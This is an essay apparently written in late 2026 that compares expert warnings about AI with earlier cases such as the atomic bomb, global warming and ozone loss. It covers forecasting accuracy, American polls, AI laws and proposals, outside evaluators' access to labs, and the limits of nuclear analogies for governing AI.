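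Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the framework is correct unless there is some break with the past, such as AI systems improving themselves in a cycle like Good's. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The best outside evidence on self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the pace of AI R&D there had doubled. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the range around that estimate at about 1.3 to 3 times and says AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Christiano also cited METR's work on Anthropic when explaining why he had become more worried.

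In an intelligence explosion, each round of improvement must lead to another at least as large, as with neutrons in uranium, or the process dies away. A doubled pace does not prove that this condition holds. METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Frisch and Peierls also kept their calculation secret, but James Chadwick could see every number in it, which outsiders who want to check METR's estimate cannot do.

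### Forecasting capability and forecasting danger

Someone who has predicted AI's progress accurately may have no special skill at predicting whether it will be dangerous. Hinton, for example, understood the technology better than almost anyone but misjudged what would happen when people used it. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result. Hinton's argument about control concerns the AI systems themselves more than a labour market, so his mistake about radiologists is only weak evidence against it.

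In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the participants' short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they expected. The specialists had forecast AI benchmarks more accurately, which is a reason to trust them about the next benchmark but doesn't settle which group is right about extinction.

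AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that researchers still need to learn how well these systems do on other kinds of question, such as what will happen if someone first takes a particular action. Most useful forecasts of danger from AI are conditional in this way, because the risk depends on whether companies slow down or governments intervene.

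Waiting for the outcome will not help much either. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a takeover at 10 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. A year without a takeover would favour the second expert by only 1.1 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and the first gave it 90 percent. It would take 24 such years to favour the second by 10 to 1, and if the first expert were right, the chance of going that long without a takeover would be only about 8 percent.

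Forecasts about earlier steps are easier to check. Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. That forecast can be checked in November 2027, though people will first have to agree on what counts as superintelligence and whether the industry slowed down.

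## When the public and governments recognised the importance of AI

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that only a few hundred people understood what was coming. By the time Christiano gave his warning in Toronto in November 2026, most Americans were already worried about AI. They may still understand less about AI than the experts do, because someone can think it is dangerous without knowing how capable it is or how fast it is improving.

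### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that nothing short of a working AGI would make people agree that AGI was near.

He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own reacted 75 percent of the time. When students sat in groups of three, only three groups out of eight reacted, even though the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. If each student had decided independently, the chance that at least one member of a group would react was

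1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 percent

A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence of a fire. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

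Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was coming, but none that would make everyone agree it was. When a machine does something impressive, people can always decide that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. The work also seems hard to the people doing it until shortly before they succeed, and anyone outside the leading project knows less than they do. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely less than four years before he produced one.

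Yudkowsky also doubted that confident sceptics had thought much about the question. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples, including a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything.

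About half of Yudkowsky's prediction has come true. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it could hold the kind of conversation that researchers had once said would impress them. Many people concluded that conversation takes less intelligence than they had thought. But Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI groups to go on ridiculing fears of extinction until the end. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton signed it too. The statement did much to make this worry respectable, which is arguably the purpose of an alarm.

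Recognition of AI's importance did not produce agreement about when AGI would arrive. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts predicted in April and May when most members of their panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it around 2050. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The institute's question may exaggerate the gap, because a panel could take years to agree that AGI had arrived. Readers had already found an error in how the institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported a similarly framed question, and the institute corrected it.

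### How the public compares with experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct comparison of public and expert views. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults from its randomly recruited panel in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts had published or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied.

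Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country. But similar shares of both groups, 56 percent of experts and about six in ten adults, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among experts, six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

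People who speak at AI conferences are not necessarily specialists in the dangers of AI. Experts who assessed 24 kinds of risk for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave each more than a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

The public may be worried about AI, but it predicted slower progress and a lower risk of major harm than experts did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for dates and probabilities. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked when AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The public's median answer was seven years later than the experts'. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the public also gave a lower probability than experts did to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50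 people or causes $100 billion in damage.

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Median year for eight-hour tasks at 80 percent success | 2030 | 2037 |
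| Median chance of a major harmful event by the end of 2050 | 62% | 35% |

The first four rows are Pew's results from 2024, and the last two are the institute's from 2026. Some of the contrast may come from who took part, because the institute's public group was mostly people who had volunteered for earlier research. They were also more optimistic about AI than Pew's sample, with 42 percent expecting it to have a positive effect on the country.

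The answers can still be consistent. Much of what people fear from AI, such as losing a job or having a company misuse their data, does not require machines that can work alone for a day. People can also worry about a disaster more than an expert does, even if they think it is less likely. When Fermi told Rabi that 10 percent was a remote possibility, Rabi worried about that risk more than Fermi did.

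How fast people expect AI to advance should affect how much danger they expect. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 percent if AI advances rapidly before 2030, and at 2 percent if it advances slowly. Members of the public who expect slow progress may therefore underestimate the extreme risks while worrying more than experts do about everyday ones.

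Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Naam estimates from other benchmarks that by September 2026 the most capable models could complete tasks well over eight hours long with 80 percent success. If that is right, the experts' median date was more than three years too late, and the public's was more than ten years too late.

### What Americans said in 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in each, although the wording of the questions made a large difference. When Pew asked 3,488 adults in June whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent chose the middle option. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

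In September Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73 percent believe there is a risk. But people could say they were concerned about what AI "could potentially" do even if they considered it very unlikely.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely included it.

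These voters may care about AI but see no party worth voting for on the issue, contrary to Jain's headline that they don't care. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults in which 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

The polls agree closely on the speed of AI development. In the same poll, from late September, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

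People know less about what AI can do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78 percent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and in Pew's February survey 49 percent used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Yet Gallup (2026) found that in several areas, more people had come to think AI did a task about as well as a person, rather than better. Opinion of AI's abilities in those areas therefore fell in a year when the length of tasks it could complete rose several times over. People probably judge AI by the chatbot they use, and few have given an AI agent a week's work.

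People who use AI every day are almost as likely to be worried about it as Americans overall (48 percent versus 50 percent), according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The share who said they were angry about it rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

### Summits, laws and proposals

Governments reacted within a year of ChatGPT's release. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in warning that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up safety institutes to test new models.

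American and British leaders then lost some of their enthusiasm. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order requiring companies to report their largest training runs to the government. A month later the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at a summit in Paris, and that year both removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Researchers continued to meet, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a second international meeting in May 2026. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the report's second edition the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date.

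With no comprehensive federal law, American states wrote their own. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws in the table, which also includes the main proposals:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
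|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | These duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours from developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
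| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits of large developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | More than 1,100 AI company employees signed it in July 2026 |
| Dario Amodei's proposals | Would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training | Published in November 2026 |
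| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |

The state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes at its September rate. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

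The US government has shown that it can act quickly without a new law. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as the kind of restriction the survey asked about, because Anthropic had already released the models.

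By September, some company leaders wanted the government to do more. Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) putting evaluators inside the labs and making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

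David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. However, Amodei's rules would apply to the leading labs and let the government stop Anthropic's own training. It would be strange for a company to want this if it were only protecting its market.

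Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, want to go much further. Their bill would also ban AI with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, argued that this would include existing systems. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

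### What outsiders still cannot see

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It released a model of the same class to the public in June. During those two months, even someone who followed every public release would have underestimated what AI could do.

Companies also know how much AI is speeding up their own research, which could be the most important evidence about what happens next. Unlike the Manhattan Project's secrets, this information belongs to private companies, so officials, like the public, must rely on them to share it.

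Outside evaluators got better access late in 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

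The comparison with bank examiners is generous to Anthropic, because examiners have legal powers and the bank does not choose them. Redactions that a company considers narrow can also remove a great deal, as they did from METR's October assessment. Still, readers can be more confident than a year earlier that METR saw the evidence. The Illinois audits and Amodei's proposals would make some outside scrutiny compulsory.

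### A shorter delay, or awareness without agreement

How long governments took to recognise the importance of AI depends on the starting date. They signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, less than four years after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law in January 2020. By comparison, the lead time was about five years for the atomic bomb and 21 years for global warming. But a scaling law does not estimate danger, and if we count from Wiener's warning in 1960, the delay was 63 years.

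The polls better support a different reading, that most people have noticed AI but disagree about what to do. About eight in ten Americans want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but that goal is compatible with almost any policy. The Rutgers survey found that 59 percent favoured strict regulation and 25 percent favoured minimal regulation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Some people may support a pause when a pollster describes it as a safety condition but reject it when it sounds like an end to the technology.

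People also disagree about who should control AI's development. In an earlier Fox News poll, men and older voters preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred to leave it to the industry. The parties are also moving apart. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious.

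More public awareness would not settle these arguments, because Amodei, Sacks and Sanders all follow AI closely and want different things. The public is no longer far behind the experts in recognising that AI could be dangerous. It still knows less than they do about what the newest systems can do, and that will probably remain true as long as companies keep their strongest models private.

Support is especially uncertain for the international effort that the AI company employees requested in July. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), 51 percent said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49 percent said it should act independently.

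## Where AI resembles the earlier cases and where it does not

People who cite the atomic bomb as a reason to heed AI experts draw two lessons from it. The first is that an expert calculation can deserve belief before anyone has seen what it describes. The second is that officials can act usefully on such a calculation, and that nuclear history suggests how. Some differences between AI and the bomb weaken only one of these lessons.

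In the table, lead times run to public recognition unless the entry names a government action.

| Case | Kind of calculation | Size of error | Lead time | Demonstration event | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Derivation | Critical mass about 77 times too low in 1940, plant cost over 40 times too low in 1941 | 5 years; under 2 to full-scale government action | Hiroshima | Crash programme, then failed talks on international control |
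| Ignition of the atmosphere | Close to a derivation | None found | None, because the work was secret | None | The test went ahead |
| Global warming | Derivation of the extra heat, partly judgement about clouds | Best estimate unchanged from 1979 to 2021 | 21 years | Heat of 1988 | Weak limits, emissions still near their peak |
| Ozone loss | Derivation with uncertain reaction rates | Estimates of 2 to 16.5 percent, none of which predicted the Antarctic hole | 13 years to a treaty | Antarctic ozone hole | Phase-out of CFCs |
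| Recombinant DNA | Judgement | The feared epidemic was very unlikely | 2 years from the warning to federal guidelines | None | Pause, then rules that the NIH later relaxed |
| Quantum code-breaking | Derivation of the attack, extrapolation and judgement for its date | Estimated machine size fell almost 900-fold in seven years | 22 years to the search for replacements | None yet | New standards and deadlines |
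| Ehrlich's famines | Extrapolation of population, judgement about food | Hundreds of millions of deaths predicted, a few million occurred | No sound calculation | None | A bestseller, and support for coercive birth control |
| AI | Extrapolation of ability, judgement about danger | Recent forecasts of ability mostly too low, danger unknown | Under 4 years from the 2020 scaling law to the Bletchley declaration | ChatGPT for ability, none for catastrophe | Disclosure laws, few limits |

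In the cases where experts mainly derived their result, the central conclusion has held up, even when some of the numbers were far off. Recombinant DNA and famine depended most on judgement, and in both cases the feared disaster did not happen. Forecasts of danger from AI also depend on judgement, which is a reason to be cautious about them, but a weak one, because these are a few famous cases and because some derivations also fail, as the predicted yield of Castle Bravo did.

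### No measured law and no single threshold

Frisch and Peierls had a formula and at least a rough value for every quantity in it. They also had a yes-or-no question, whether a country could produce a critical mass, and one test explosion would answer it. AI forecasters extend curves fitted to past models, then judge what a model further along the curve could do. The physicists' success is a reason to trust derivations but gives little support to fitted curves, and this difference weakens the forecasting lesson more than any other.

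Solar power is a better precedent for AI's trend lines, because simple trend models predicted its progress better than experts did. Those models still usually underestimated progress, as have recent forecasts of AI's abilities. This is a good reason to take the trends seriously a year or two ahead. It doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI, because there is no series of past losses of control to extrapolate from.

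Narayanan and Kapoor make a more radical objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, where they call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. They argue that an AI system's effects depend heavily on where people use it and how much access they give it, so nobody can tell on the day of its release whether it will transform the economy, and people could identify AGI only in retrospect. They also reject the idea of a critical point after which humanity could no longer stay in control.

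Lacking a threshold hinders forecasters less than lacking a law. Warming has no single threshold either, yet scientists calculated it well. Even the atomic bomb was a sudden jump only by some measures. Ord notes that plutonium is about three million times as explosive as TNT by weight, but that an additional bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki probably cost more than the equivalent amount of TNT. Explosive power per dollar therefore did not jump. AI might likewise change computer security abruptly while its effect on the wider economy grows slowly.

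The lack of a threshold makes AI harder to govern. Seismologists can detect nuclear tests, so governments can ban them and notice violations. A ban on "AGI" would first need a definition of the term, and any definition would be partly arbitrary.

### A commercial product instead of a secret weapon

In 1946 Congress gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and banned the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) writes that American officials expected to keep their monopoly for the foreseeable future. It ended with the Soviet test of 1949. Vermeer thinks a country's attempt to be the sole owner of the most advanced AI might prove equally unrealistic.

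Governments do not start with even a temporary monopoly on AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. More than a billion people now use AI. This wide access makes some forecasts easier to check, because anyone can test a released model, whereas no outsider could test a bomb design in 1944.

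The lesson about governance applies much less well to AI. A government could take control of plutonium without disrupting many businesses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that limits on military AI would also have to restrict economic AI, greatly reducing a country's productivity, and that this is the most important barrier to an agreement. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists find new drugs but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Once a developer has released such a model openly, nobody can recall the copies, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further.

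Klyman and Piliero contrast this with the "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear technology. Those lines were less clear in 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants doubted that inspectors could tell a peaceful programme from a weapons programme. Governments later sharpened the distinction by agreeing rules on enriching uranium and by inspecting power plants, so the separation is partly a result of regulation, not just a natural advantage of nuclear technology.

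The strongest argument for keeping some of the governing lesson is that advanced AI also needs scarce physical equipment. Companies train it on large numbers of specialised chips, and Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary computing power. A few companies build most of the leading models, which makes the CFC industry a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project, because CFCs were also commercial products with few makers, and governments phased them out. But users would notice if governments took AI away, whereas most people hardly noticed when their spray cans changed.

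### Experts who gain from being believed

Frisch and Peierls had nothing to sell, whereas an AI executive who says that AGI is close may attract investors, customers and staff. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes a source saying of companies such as OpenAI that the term AGI is "central to their marketing efforts".

Others gain from doubt, such as a company that can avoid costly safety rules if officials think the danger is remote. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, cites an argument about fisheries that applies more widely. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and political pressure tends to push the official estimate upwards, so fleets overfish even where laws exist to prevent it.

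An AI company can have a motive to exaggerate what its models can do and, at the same time, a motive to play down the harm. Some critics suspect companies of exaggerating the harm too, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. An outsider who knows that a forecaster has an interest therefore can't tell whether to adjust the forecast up or down. This weakens the forecasting lesson, and also the governing lesson when the same companies help to write the rules.

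Experts with a financial stake in a question can still calculate well, as Exxon's scientists did with global warming. The company's stake more clearly affected what its chief executive told the public. By analogy, an AI company's internal test results should be more informative than its leaders' speeches, which is a good reason to let outside evaluators see the results.

### Specialists who disagree, and rules that must come first

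By the end of 1941, committees in Britain and the United States had concluded that a uranium bomb would probably work. AI specialists have reached no such agreement about danger. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 3 percent in the 2022 tournament, while Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI at 90 percent. Vermeer found that scenarios of an AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear war scenarios, which were realistic and well defined.

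Disagreement weakens both lessons because officials have no accepted estimate to act on, and governments rarely agree to expensive limits on a danger they don't believe in. Those who defend the comparison can reply that Szilard and Fermi disagreed too, until measurements settled whether a chain reaction was possible. The physicists knew which measurements they needed to answer that question, though they never agreed on what would follow from using the bomb. But nobody has designed an experiment that would show whether people can keep control of a system much more intelligent than themselves.

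The timing also differs. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and governments banned their use in 1925 but did not agree a comprehensive convention until 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, came in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that governments learned from seeing both kinds of weapon used, whereas rules for the most dangerous AI would have to come before anyone deployed it. The paper concedes that its short deadline for AI is a conjecture, unlike the historical intervals for the older weapons.

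This is a problem for the governing lesson, but a smaller one if Hiroshima mattered less to the treaties than people assume. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The 23-year wait supports that view. Governments and companies also sometimes act before a demonstration event, as they did when the US banned CFC sprays and when internet encryption was replaced. In those cases, though, the precautions were fairly cheap and those taking them agreed on how the harm would occur.

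### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

The fullest defence of keeping the comparison despite so many differences comes from Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language research that used nuclear history or theory to give advice on AI, and also checked the works' reference lists. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

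The 43 works address four problems: managing a powerful technology in its early years, rivalry between countries, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz found that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI to be much like a nuclear weapon.

Some works borrow concepts from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters countries from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Other works use the Baruch Plan as a caution against proposals that lock in one country's lead, and many explain why an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, would struggle to monitor software. The comparison can also widen the options people are willing to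 discuss. Governments seriously considered international ownership of uranium mines in 1946, so a proposal for international control of AI has some precedent.

Concepts borrowed from nuclear strategy can mislead if nobody checks whether their conditions hold for AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. A threat to sabotage a superintelligence project works only if the rival can tell that the project exists and how far it has got, because the sabotage would have to come before the project succeeded. Hatz's review may underrepresent researchers who concluded that nuclear history offered no guidance, since they would have had little reason to write a paper that met its criteria. The review is good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but not of how often the resulting advice is right.

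Critics mostly object to something narrower than what Hatz defends. Klyman and Piliero conclude in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the differences matter more than the similarities and that a "copy and paste" approach to nuclear rules would fail. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to affect international security as other innovations without direct physical force have.

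Yet Klyman and Piliero also draw lessons from the Cold War. They recommend that the United States and China share safety technology, as the Americans told the Soviets about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They also suggest adapting the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires each side to give notice of dangerous naval manoeuvres, so that countries would give notice before large AI training runs. Both proposals use Cold War precedents in the cautious way Hatz describes. Jeffrey Ding, whose study of nuclear safety cooperation is included in the review, warns that sharing more complex safety technology takes a great deal of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets.

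*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for still using nuclear weapons as its main precedent: the risks are of similar size, the superpowers left the longest record of rivals building trust through verification, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The verification record is the best reason. Researchers' familiarity with deterrence makes the argument easier to follow, but not more likely to be correct.

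Vermeer proposes using several precedents and choosing between them as AI develops. The nuclear model would suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI turned out to pose little risk, it could have light rules like those of the internet, which engineers developed through shared standards. Dangerous AI that many people could build would be closer to genetic engineering, where much of the governance has come from scientists' shared norms.

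Vermeer treats encryption software as a cautionary case. The American government tried to stop it from spreading abroad but failed because people could freely copy the knowledge and code. A rule that depends on controlling copies of an AI model might fail in the same way.

The genetic engineering model has failed too. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared, scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos for reproduction. In 2018 a Chinese scientist nevertheless announced the birth of babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about the work but did not stop it. The scientist later went to prison for three years. If advanced AI becomes cheap enough for small groups to build, a norm that almost everyone respects may not be enough.

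### Ord's traveller and the argument from espionage

Ord compares the history of the bomb's development to a detailed account of another traveller's journey "in a nearby land", and warns against using it as a map. The history can suggest what kinds of problems AI might bring, but not where they will arise. Ord also cautions against drawing too much from one case and suggests studying others, such as radar, the space race and the slow, dispersed development of semiconductors.

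Ord lists espionage as one of the dangers. Some people have proposed building more powerful AI first and working on safety and control just before it reaches general intelligence. This plan assumes the leading group will have time to spare. Los Alamos was a secret wartime laboratory, but Soviet spies still obtained key ideas from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. If AI ideas leaked at that rate, a company that left a year of safety work until the end might find a rival only a few months behind it. Ord concludes that safety research has to happen alongside the rest of AI development.

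The Soviet Union had unusual advantages in spying, including a large network of agents and recruits who believed in communism. Ord accepts this objection but guesses that spying will remain effective, and suggests that belief in open technology could motivate leaks as communism once did.

Ord's argument may also underestimate the leader's head start. The Soviet Union had detailed bomb designs by October 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949, because it also had to build the factories. Similarly, a rival who steals an AI idea still needs a large supply of chips to train a model. But running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it did, and nuclear weapons have no direct parallel to this, according to the work on controlling chips in Hatz's review. The threat of model theft therefore supports Ord's conclusion more strongly than the threat of leaked ideas does.

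Ignorance about a rival can be dangerous as well. After the first American reactor worked in December 1942, physicists realised that radioactive material from a reactor could poison an enemy's food supply. They knew so little about the German programme that they feared Germany might already have a stock of it, and by mid-1943 some had begun working out how to make such a weapon themselves. They dropped the idea once they judged a German attack of this kind unlikely. AI developers who keep their progress secret may similarly provoke competitors into preparing for a threat that doesn't exist.

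Ord also discusses the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If five laboratories could each publish a dangerous method and four think it would do more harm than good, the fifth can still publish it. A simple remedy is for the groups to pool their estimates and follow the middle one, but this works only among those who agree to do it. Fermi accepted a majority view of this kind in March 1939, but the French group had not joined the agreement and published anyway.

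### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects nearly every attempt to govern a new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm becomes clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could still have changed its basic design easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that millions of cars would cause.

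An early expert calculation is valuable because it can show a technology's effects while the technology is still easy to change. But it can come too late. When Manabe and Wetherald calculated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1967, the world economy already ran on fossil fuels. By contrast, when biologists met at Asilomar, few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, so control was easy, but nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were.

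AI has both problems at once. People already depend on AI products, and investors have committed enormous sums, but nobody knows what the next few generations of models will do. Collingridge thought a technology was especially hard to correct if it came in large units, required a lot of capital and needed specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have all three features.

Parson thinks the dilemma is real but has often been manageable. Collingridge saw nuclear power as its clearest example, yet by Parson's account regulators have controlled the risk of accidents well. Even Chernobyl, the worst accident, will cause an estimated 4,000 premature deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Nuclear regulators could require several layers of protection without predicting every possible failure. They oversaw a small number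 of plants with expert operators, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Parson admits that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters.

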